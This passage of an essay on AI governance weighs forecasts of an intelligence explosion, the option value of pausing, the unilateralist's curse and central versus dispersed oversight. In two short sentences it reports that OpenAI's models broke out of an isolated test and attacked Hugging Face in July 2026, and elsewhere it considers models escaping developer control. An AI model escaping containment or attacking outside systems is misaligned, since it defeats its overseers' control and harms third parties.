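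Nielsen supports part of Buterin's case. Whether a discovery is ruinous depends on what defences people already have and the order in which they invent things. For example, long-range missiles would have been less threatening if someone had built an effective missile shield first. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. He thinks a recipe for easily made machines that copy themselves without limit might be one. The only protection might then be to suppress the research that leads to such recipes. Nielsen doesn't prove that they exist, and he says he expects them partly because of intuitions that scientists acquire in training.

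In a lecture, More (2006) replied that regulation would do little to stop terrorists, since none of them would submit a weapon to the authorities for approval. He also feared that global regulation would impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. His point about terrorists is true of rules that rely on attackers to come forward, but not of controls on suppliers. For example, a company that sells made-to-order DNA can refuse a dangerous order even if the customer lies about its purpose.

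Thierer makes an exception for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, where he allows restrictions in advance. He therefore accepts the objection in principle but leaves open how anyone could show that an untried technology meets the test. The proactionary principle has the same difficulty, because it gives known dangers priority over hypothetical ones, and a new kind of catastrophe is hypothetical until it first happens.

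Buterin makes the largest concession. He was most persuaded by the criticism that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for defences to be ready. If liability proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer computers, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to run, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army or a favoured company.

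This would be very powerful central oversight, although the authority could only stop everyone at once and so could not choose a winner. Because all three signatures would be required, any one of the bodies could halt advanced AI everywhere by refusing to sign, and a government that gained control of one could blackmail the rest of the world. Buterin prefers this to having the United States race for a decisive lead and then dictate terms to China, which he thinks could combine the dangers of rivalry with those of centralization.

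He regards the pause as temporary because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. People would have to use the delay to secure their computers and prepare for engineered diseases. If Nielsen is right that some weapons have no defence, even a well-used delay would leave people exposed once laptops caught up.

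## What exactly would become unpredictable

Bostrom would build strong institutions in advance, partly because nobody knows which technology will prove ruinous, while More distrusts such institutions partly because nobody knows what an untried technology will do. Both appeal to the future's unpredictability, but some aspects of the future can be predicted even when others can't. Seismologists can't say when the next great earthquake will hit a city, but engineers know enough about how earthquakes damage brick walls to write a building code.

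People who call the Singularity unpredictable may mean its date, the inventions it would bring, the actions of machines more capable than humans, or its effects on society. Each is hard to predict for a different reason.

### The date

Anyone who wants to date an intelligence explosion has to extend a curve, and data on the early part of the curve may not settle where it goes. Suppose ability grows according to some rule dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function and not just the power kA^p. At ability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity therefore takes

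t* = ∫ dA/f(A), summed from A₀ to infinity

If f is above zero at every level of ability, growth is singular exactly when this sum is finite. Ord points out that the sum depends on f at all of those levels, but researchers can measure f only at the levels machines have already reached. Later growth could be fast enough to make up for slow growth now, or slow enough to offset fast growth now.

In the earlier example with p = 2, ability starts at 1, reaches 100 in year 9.9 and becomes infinite in year 10. If some shortage stops the percentage growth rate from rising once ability reaches 100, growth is exponential from then on. Ability is then only about 272 in year 10, and it never becomes infinite. Someone with perfect data for the first 9.9 years could not have told the two cases apart.

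Ord gives an example in which ability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third, with the growth rate continuing to rise by ten percentage points a month. Ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and 81 million times after two, but it would still be finite at every date. The smooth version of this curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Many readers of the economic literature would have expected a singularity here, because under the equation dA/dt = kA^p all growth faster than exponential is singular.

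Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching how p changes and how far the generation time can shrink. On the smooth curve, a researcher would measure a p of about 2.1 after three months but only 1.07 after a year, and it would keep falling towards 1. That decline is a useful clue, but real measurements of AI ability are too rough to reliably distinguish 1.07 from 1.

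Governments need to know when machines will be able to do a particular thing, such as help an amateur make a virus. They seldom need to know whether a curve goes to infinity. Two curves that don't separate until year 9.9 give the same date for any capability reached before then.

### The inventions

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show that nobody can foresee new knowledge. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict its later stages, as Marx claimed to have done with the fall of capitalism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper had developed the main arguments by 1935 but later decided they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He therefore added what he considered a refutation in the preface.

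McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

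The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended that step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who had described the internet in 1957 in enough detail to build it would have invented it then. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He later published a formal argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, a superintelligent machine couldn't foresee its own discoveries, though the argument as stated leaves open whether the machine could foresee what slower human researchers were about to find.

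McDonough illustrates the point with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery, so it does not rule out predicting how well a technology will perform, which people can often do without knowing how it will work. Nobody in 1971 could have described the chips of 2014, but someone who extended Moore's law would have been roughly right about their capacity. Popper would have called Moore's law a trend rather than a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that trends exist and are useful to observe, but insisted that they can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. For chips, one condition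 was that companies kept spending more on research. The forecast that capacity would keep doubling depended on that condition, and Popper did not object to conditional forecasts.

Some inventions also look unforeseeable only to people who lack the relevant knowledge. Nielsen tells of Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but nothing in chemical explosives suggests that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction more than a decade before Leahy spoke. A few decades before Szilard, hardly anyone could have suspected it, and Popper's argument applies to that period rather than to Leahy's mistake.

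The argument would have been just as valid in 1800, so it gives no reason to think the present is unusual. Acceleration matters because it brings unforeseeable discoveries closer. If engineers can roughly foresee the next twenty years of work at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would complete that work in two years.

### The actions of a more capable agent

Vinge never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar one, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article, quotes Vinge's account of this but argues that people can know something about minds greater than their own.

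In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess that either man will play the move he himself thinks is best. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win, and the game could prove him wrong. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end, not about any single move.

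*Vingean uncertainty* extends the example with a second program, RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator estimates the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities every turn. The spectator is then equally uncertain about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move from Deep Blue suggests that the program has found something the spectator missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

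This kind of prediction also works for simple machines. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of visitors. The result is predictable because the system keeps correcting deviations from a fixed target.

An observer has to know an agent's goal to predict the outcome of its actions. Yudkowsky can predict how Kasparov's game will end because he knows what Kasparov wants and what counts as success. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know, he can predict where the car will stop without being able to predict any of the turns. If he didn't know where his friend was going, he couldn't predict the destination either.

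The observer also has to know that the agent is strong enough to overcome the obstacles it faces. A thermostat can't keep a room at 20°C if the heater is too small. If two players as good as Kasparov meet, an observer can't tell which of them will win just from knowing that both want to. The chess example therefore applies better to a world with one dominant machine than to one with several rival machines of about equal ability.

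Chess also has fixed limits. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can rely on this because the program can't touch the board. An AI agent with access to a computer network has many more options, and the people watching it may not have thought of them all. OpenAI's testers presumably did not expect their models to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

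An observer who doesn't know a machine's aim can still infer some things about it. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a huge alien machine. From its superconducting cables they could infer that it carries electricity efficiently, and so that a capable designer built it for some purpose, without learning what the purpose was. Similarly, one might expect a machine with almost any ambitious aim to seek energy and computing power. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what the machine would do with them.

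Vinge's claim about the limits of prediction therefore depends mainly on whether people can find out what a superhuman machine is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it to look for winning positions. Developers train today's AI systems with examples and rewards, and a system may pick up an aim its developers did not intend. Winning at chess is also an unusually clear aim. Someone told only that a machine aims to benefit humanity would still know very little about the world it would create.

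### The effects on society

Popper thought that astronomy had misled social scientists. Astronomers can predict unconditionally that an eclipse will happen on a certain day, but only because the solar system is isolated, repeats itself and hardly changes. Human society has none of these properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his conclusion that success in predicting eclipses is no reason to expect "that we can predict revolutions".

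He did not object to conditional predictions, which say that a stated change will lead to a stated result. McDonough's example is an economist who forecasts the effect of a precisely defined tax cut over the next year. Such a forecast is less reliable over ten years and nearly worthless over fifty. The warning that more efficient software will make rules based on computing power ineffective is also a conditional prediction, and it can be right even if nobody knows when that will happen.

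When people are slow to adopt new technology, anyone who watches which inventions are leaving the laboratories has some warning of their effects.

People can also make a forecast false by reacting to it. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own forecast by publishing an account of what was wrong with capitalism, which gave capitalists a chance to fix some of it. Nielsen sees the same difficulty in arguments about AI catastrophe, since a sufficiently strong argument that a disaster is coming would probably lead people to prevent it. This makes a forecaster's record harder to judge, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have worked or there may never have been any danger.

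More intelligence would not remove all of these limits. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball to show why. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. A measuring instrument a million times more precise would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Ord likewise expects some prediction problems to be hopeless even for an optimal reasoner, both in chaotic systems and where other agents make their own decisions.

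Chaos makes the path unpredictable, but not always the result. As another of Yudkowsky's readers remarked, everyone knows that the pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A government that asks even a very capable AI system which country will suffer a financial crisis in 2040 may get no useful answer. It could still learn that a bank with hardly any reserves will fail in almost any crisis.

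### The record of dated forecasts

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this in 1993 and predicted in his essay's abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the text, he acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. He therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

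Kurzweil's best-known predictions are human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They agreed on detailed rules, so the bet should be easier to settle than most claims about machine intelligence.

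| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993, abstract | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Nobody had created it by then |
| Vinge, 1993, text | Not before 2005 and not after 2030 | Right about 2005, and open until the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level machines by 2029 | Open |
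| Kurzweil | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A detailed course of AI progress up to and beyond 2027 | Too fast for 2025, and otherwise open |

The last entry is the most informative because it made many small predictions that could soon be checked. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. By its own assessment, progress on the things it could measure was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. This was a real error, but it hardly shows that forecasting is impossible.

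Vinge's essay also offers early tests of his forecast. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If he was wrong about the Singularity, he expected progress in computer hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. The speed of individual processors did stop rising rapidly around 2005, but the overall capacity of chips kept growing for many years. This mildly supports his forecast, because the levelling-off did not occur in the form he described.

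### Errors and disagreements

AI experts don't necessarily agree on when general AI will arrive. In 2020, the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system roughly fifty years away. By about 2023 the median had moved to the early 2030s, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, expected it in 2047.

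Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus question concerns a single system that passes a specific set of tests, so a person could accept both dates without contradiction.

The Metaculus question remains open, so the change in its median since 2020 doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong. Later forecasters have seen more evidence and reached a different view. If the current median is about right, the 2020 median was several decades too late, which would be a larger error than Good's and in the opposite direction.

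Disagreement can also come from ignorance of the present. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants thought that computers would match the power of the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing the first gap would take about 15 years and closing the second about 50. These people could have agreed about the pace of progress and still differed by 35 years about the date. Better neuroscience would have reduced their disagreement without making the future easier to predict.

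Experts on a panel can agree and still be wrong, because they may all share the same mistaken assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is evidence of error because it compares forecasts with results, whereas the gap between 2032 and 2050 is only evidence of disagreement.

### Whether the errors are growing

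The record doesn't show that prediction is getting worse. Good and *AI 2027* predicted too much too soon, the institute's experts seem to have predicted too little, and several of the most famous predicted dates are still in the future. The forecasts also differ too much in subject and time horizon to show a trend.

Faster progress should, however, worsen the forecasts of someone who describes future AI systems correctly but is always six months wrong about when they will appear. It should improve the forecasts of someone who knows the pace of progress but misjudges by a factor of eight how much ability some task requires.

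| Ability doubles every | Error about ability on a given date, if the timing is six months out | Error about timing, if the ability needed is eight times out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 21 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 12 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 6 months |

As progress speeds up, it becomes harder to predict what machines will be able to do on a given date, because machines improve more in the time by which a forecast is off. Predictions of when machines will manage a particular task have smaller errors, because if the task turns out to require more than expected, faster progress makes up the difference sooner. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law depends more on the first kind of forecast, since it mainly wants to know what systems will exist in two years.

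To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to ask forecasters the same kinds of question every year, always about events the same distance ahead, such as two years. Forecasters would give probabilities, which researchers could grade with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If average scores rose in the years and fields in which AI advanced fastest, and stayed level elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the acceleration was making events harder to predict.

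Researchers would also need to compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the latest trend. If only the forecasters became less accurate, the fault would be theirs, but if the rule did too, the future would be getting harder to predict, at least with current methods. The institute's panel answers repeated surveys and could eventually supply this data, but two-year forecasts made in 2026 can't be graded until 2028.

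## Does unpredictability support or undermine central oversight?

Governments will have to decide how much power to give an AI regulator long before anyone can check those forecasts. In March 2023, two well-known bloggers disagreed about whether this much uncertainty is a reason to go ahead with AI or to hold back.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI development in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). In his view, most living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history", without radical technological change, and AI is about to end that. Nobody foresaw the Scientific Revolution or the religious wars that printing helped bring about. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies only imperfectly and the later ones not at all. He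 therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about forecasts of human extinction, since every specific future, including that one, is unlikely. He also suspects that long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society.

Cowen rejected the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, because he thought people couldn't choose to stay on the ground. He argued that the stable period was ending anyway, partly because American dominance was under strain, so a country that refused AI would go through the upheaval without getting the benefits. He didn't expect international cooperation and saw no sense in waiting for China to take the lead, though he supported technical work on safety and had paid for some of it. Two months later, Cowen (2023) posted a summary of his political objection in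 *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, which was that people worried about AI were too willing to empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

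Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps the record of past inventions is comforting, since none of the hundred or so major ones since the start of farming has killed everybody. Alexander countered that, by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human-like predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out each time. Nobody knows that the later species did the killing, but the example shows that whether the record is comforting depends on which past events count as similar to AI, which people disagree about.

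Counting possible futures does not give the probability of extinction. If extinction had a probability of 1 per cent because it was one of a hundred possible futures, thinking of another hundred harmless futures would halve that estimate. "Everyone dies" also covers many possible futures, just as "the plane crashes" covers many possible accidents.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety, but his own rule for total ignorance, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, is no better. It is another way of counting futures, with two on the list instead of a hundred. A person who knows nothing about whether AI will kill people, enslave them or make them rich can't give each outcome 50 per cent, because the total would be 150 per cent. Alexander's estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction comes from years of thinking about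 AI, and should be judged on that thinking.

Cowen isn't consistently agnostic either. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-term forecast he says nobody can make. His claim that holding back would not preserve the old stability is more robust, because it doesn't depend on AI's effects being unknowable.

Alexander also complains that a "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. The number matters because it can determine whether going ahead with AI is worthwhile. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 200 if it ends in disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, going ahead is worth 7.9 on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, it is worth −11. The expected benefit and loss are equal when the chance is a little under 5 per cent. Someone who is truly agnostic can't say whether the chance is above or below that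 figure, and so has no grounds for recommending either going ahead or halting.

### Knowing that change will be profound

The futurist David Wood thinks people can be sure that something enormous is coming without knowing what it is. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines the Singularity partly by its unpredictable outcomes, yet still calls for urgent action. He imagines a terrorist's nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when it will go off, but everybody knows the result will be devastating. Similarly, Wood argues, people can expect minds far more intelligent than their own to have ideas and intentions nobody can now conceive of, and to change the world profoundly.

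Wood's comparison with nuclear weapons is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a change must be small because its form is unknown. But people know what a nuclear bomb does, and don't know only when one might be used. With a superhuman machine they don't know the effects either, and a profound change could be wonderful. Wood accepts this and insists that any serious discussion must allow for both very good and very bad outcomes. His argument is a reason to take the Singularity seriously and prepare for it, but it doesn't show which institution should do the preparing.

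In dw2's *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023), Wood describes people who reason that only an autocratic world government could monitor AI closely enough, that such a government would be terrible, and that the risk from AI therefore can't be so bad. The last step is plainly wrong, since a terrible remedy doesn't make the risk smaller. But if only an autocratic world government could do the monitoring, people would still have to choose between autocracy and inadequately monitored AI. Wood hopes for "middle ways", with global monitoring and auditing but no autocracy, and says people still need to find them.

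### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise account of when uncertainty is a reason to hold back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows what it is worth in its natural state. Developers who leave a forest alone now can still clear it next year, but they can't bring it back once it's cleared. If people may learn more in the meantime, leaving the forest alone has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value and others often shorten to option value.

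The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it after a delay brings 140. If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. An owner who finds out which case is true before deciding whether to clear it gets 230 on average. The extra 40 comes from being able to act on the discovery.

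The same method works for a dangerous new kind of AI. Suppose again that going ahead brings +10 with a probability of 0.9 and an irreversible −200 with a probability of 0.1. Going ahead at once is then worth −11, and stopping for good is worth 0. A government could also wait, at a cost of 2, while researchers look for the danger. If the danger is real, they find it with probability q, and they never raise a false alarm. The government stops if they find it and goes ahead if they don't. This plan is worth

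0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 200 − 2 = 20q − 13

| Chance q that waiting reveals a real danger | Value of waiting, then going ahead unless warned | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | Stop |
| 0.1 | −11 | Stop |
| 0.5 | −3 | Stop |
| 0.65 | 0 | Stop or wait |
| 0.8 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 7 | Wait |

Waiting is better than stopping only if q is above 0.65. If q is zero, waiting is the worst of the three choices, because the government bears the losses from delay and then takes the same risk. Delay is worthwhile when people learn something from it, and what they learn has to be reliable, since the absence of a warning is only moderately reassuring. At q = 0.65, having seen no warning lowers the probability of disaster from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

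Advocates of a pause often argue that the world should wait because AI is so unpredictable. The calculation supports them if research can reduce that unpredictability. According to the strongest form of the prediction-limit claim, nothing can reduce it, so a pause would be pointless and people would have to choose between stopping for good and going ahead.

The result also depends on the damage being irreversible. If people could repair the damage and limit the total loss to 20 instead of 200, going ahead at once would be worth +7. Waiting would be worth 5 + 2q, which is never more than 7 however good the research is.

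Cowen's objection lowers the value of stopping. If the old stability is ending anyway, stopping may be worth, say, −5 instead of 0, and waiting then needs a q of only 0.4 to beat it. Going ahead at once is still the worst of the three options unless stopping is worth less than −11 or research can find almost nothing. The objection is therefore a reason not to stop forever, but only a weak reason to hurry.

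Rivals are a bigger problem. A company that waits while its competitors go ahead is set back by the delay but still faces the danger, because a disaster they caused would harm it too. Waiting is an option only if everyone who could cause the disaster waits. This is an argument for an authority with power over all developers, but a weaker one for a national regulator, unless the dangerous developers are all in one country.

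### Learning by going ahead

The example assumes that researchers can look for the danger while the project is paused. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that this isn't always possible. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the California seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. If people can learn only by going ahead, uncertainty becomes a reason to do some of the work now, though a small amount may be enough, as when the oil company drills a few exploratory wells.

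*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI in practice, faster adoption generally reveals those harms sooner, so that regulators can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption can be reversed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal, Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms. Laboratory tests cannot show, for example, how schools would change if every pupil had a chatbot.

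A society can notice these harms and respond to them. But people may first learn that a model can escape its developer's control or design a virus when it causes a disaster. Researchers can study some of these abilities in isolated tests, though OpenAI's models broke out of such a test in July 2026.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that it is usually best to adopt a risky technology slowly at first and then faster as society learns about it. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. In this model, rapid progress therefore makes caution more valuable, contrary to the common claim that it leaves no time for caution.

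*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes people learning about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because they can't undo it, but waiting delays benefits they want soon. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn and that works whatever the company believes or wants. A fixed ceiling can't do this because it stays the same when the evidence changes.

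The June 2026 paper also calls the 2023 open letter for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came a month after the paper was published. Even without that attack, a good outcome would be weak evidence that going ahead was wise. In the example above, going ahead is a bad bet even though it turns out well nine times out of ten.

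Any pause requires someone to decide when it should start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later one of the same length. Knowledge from the early pause protects more of the models that follow, but some of it may no longer apply to the most capable ones. Researchers may learn more during a later pause because they can study stronger models, but that knowledge comes too late to protect earlier models. If research is equally productive at both times and the knowledge keeps its full value, the early pause is better. Nobody has measured either condition well enough to choose a date.

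### The unilateralist's curse

Under dispersed control, the danger that somebody makes a fatal mistake grows with the number of developers. For a hundred independent developers with a 1 per cent chance each, it is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent

Careful, well-meaning people can also make this mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everybody and can each start a project alone. Some overestimate the project's value and others underestimate it, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly overestimates the value of a harmful project. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

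Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a couple of dozen rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have brought rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and ruined vast areas of farmland.

People can avoid the unilateralist's curse without a central authority. They can share their information before they act. If they can't, each can demand stronger evidence than usual, since the others have probably considered the same project and declined. They can also agree to a vote. Suppose five people judge a project whose true value is below zero by as much as their typical error. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly approving it, and the same chance of mistakenly rejecting a project whose value is equally far above zero.

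| Rule for the five | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Anyone can block it | 0.01% | 58% |

The single overseer does much better than five people each acting alone, but much worse than the same five people voting. The overseer's errors bind everybody, and nobody else's judgement corrects them. Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes, so a committee whose members all rely on the same adviser is little better than one person.

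In the last row, the curse works in reverse, because any one member can block a good project. Bostrom and his colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Giving everyone a veto suits decisions where a wrong approval would be fatal and a wrong refusal would be harmful but survivable. For ordinary decisions, it would stop most good projects. Buterin's emergency pause, with its three required signatures, is also biased towards stopping.

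Central licensing weakens the curse only if it reduces the number of attempts or the risk of each one. A regulator who approves a hundred systems, with a 1 per cent chance each time of letting a fatal one through, also has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. If a hundred developers each make a fatal mistake 1 per cent of the time, a regulator who catches half of those mistakes cuts the overall chance from 63 to 39 per cent, and one who catches nine in ten cuts it to about 10 per cent.

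When mistakes stay local, dispersed decision-making is safer. Suppose a hundred cities each choose their own AI system to run the water supply, and each choice has a 1 per cent chance of failing. On average, one city will lose its water, and the chance that more than five will is below one in a thousand. If a national office chooses one system for all of them, there is a 1 per cent chance that every city loses its water on the same day. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the first, the other cities can lend water and learn from the failure.

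Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably disapproved. They suggest that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse did some good by counteracting that hostility. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere and that people who want to stop something should point to the specific harm.

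Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, narrows the disagreement. He argues that existing institutions already deal with the curse in most fields. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. The curse is dangerous where no such safeguards exist, which is most likely with rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong wrote that all three would apply to future AI. This answers the historical objection fairly well, since Ellsberg's leak could not have ended civilization. It also means the case for central control weakens as ordinary safeguards improve.

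### If nobody can steer, can an authority?

The Singularity claim itself supports a simpler objection to central oversight. If nobody can foresee or steer events after the Singularity, a central authority can't either. The premise its advocates use to justify giving it vast powers therefore implies that those powers won't work.

If the strong prediction-limit claim is correct, the objection holds for the period after the Singularity. But it applies equally to dispersed control, because courts, competing companies and local engineers would be no better at predicting events than a world government. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer many decision-makers to one.

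It also does not apply to the period beforehand. Wood thinks that once superhuman AI exists "it will likely be too late", so people must act before then. An unpredictable date strengthens this point, because a government that waits for the danger to become obvious may have no warning. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 10 per cent in any year, and a government needs two years to build the means of responding. It has an 81 per cent chance of finishing in time if it starts now, but only 48 per cent if it starts in five years.

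But acting beforehand helps only if people know which actions would make things better. Wood quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about "singular points" at which a tiny influence has enormous results. For example, a deviation too small to notice may determine which of two valleys a traveller on a watershed descends into. If the Singularity is like that, a regulator who nudges developers towards one design can't know what outcome the nudge will lead to.

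People could stop research before the decisive step without knowing what outcomes might follow. They would only need to know roughly when that step was approaching. Even that is hard, because Vinge expected the step to surprise the researchers who took it. A cautious authority would have to stop research well before that point, and would forbid many useful systems that were never dangerous.

Somebody would also have to decide when to lift the halt. If people can never learn what superhuman machines would do, no evidence could justify doing so. This is the q = 0 case, in which a temporary pause gains nothing. Someone who holds the strong prediction-limit claim can consistently argue for a permanent ban or no ban, but not for a pause until the future becomes clear.

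Most advocates of a pause hold the weaker view that researchers could learn to check what a machine is trying to do, even if nobody could predict its individual actions. If that is possible, an authority could use the pause to develop the checks and then approve machines that passed them. The self-defeat objection would then fail, because the authority would not need to foresee everything the machines did.

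### How much oversight the uncertainty justifies

Unpredictability by itself supports neither central nor dispersed control. The better choice depends on whether people could undo a mistake, whether one failure would harm everybody, and whether the overseer learns about new dangers faster than the people it oversees. These conditions can differ between AI systems, and they affect the case for each grade of central oversight differently.

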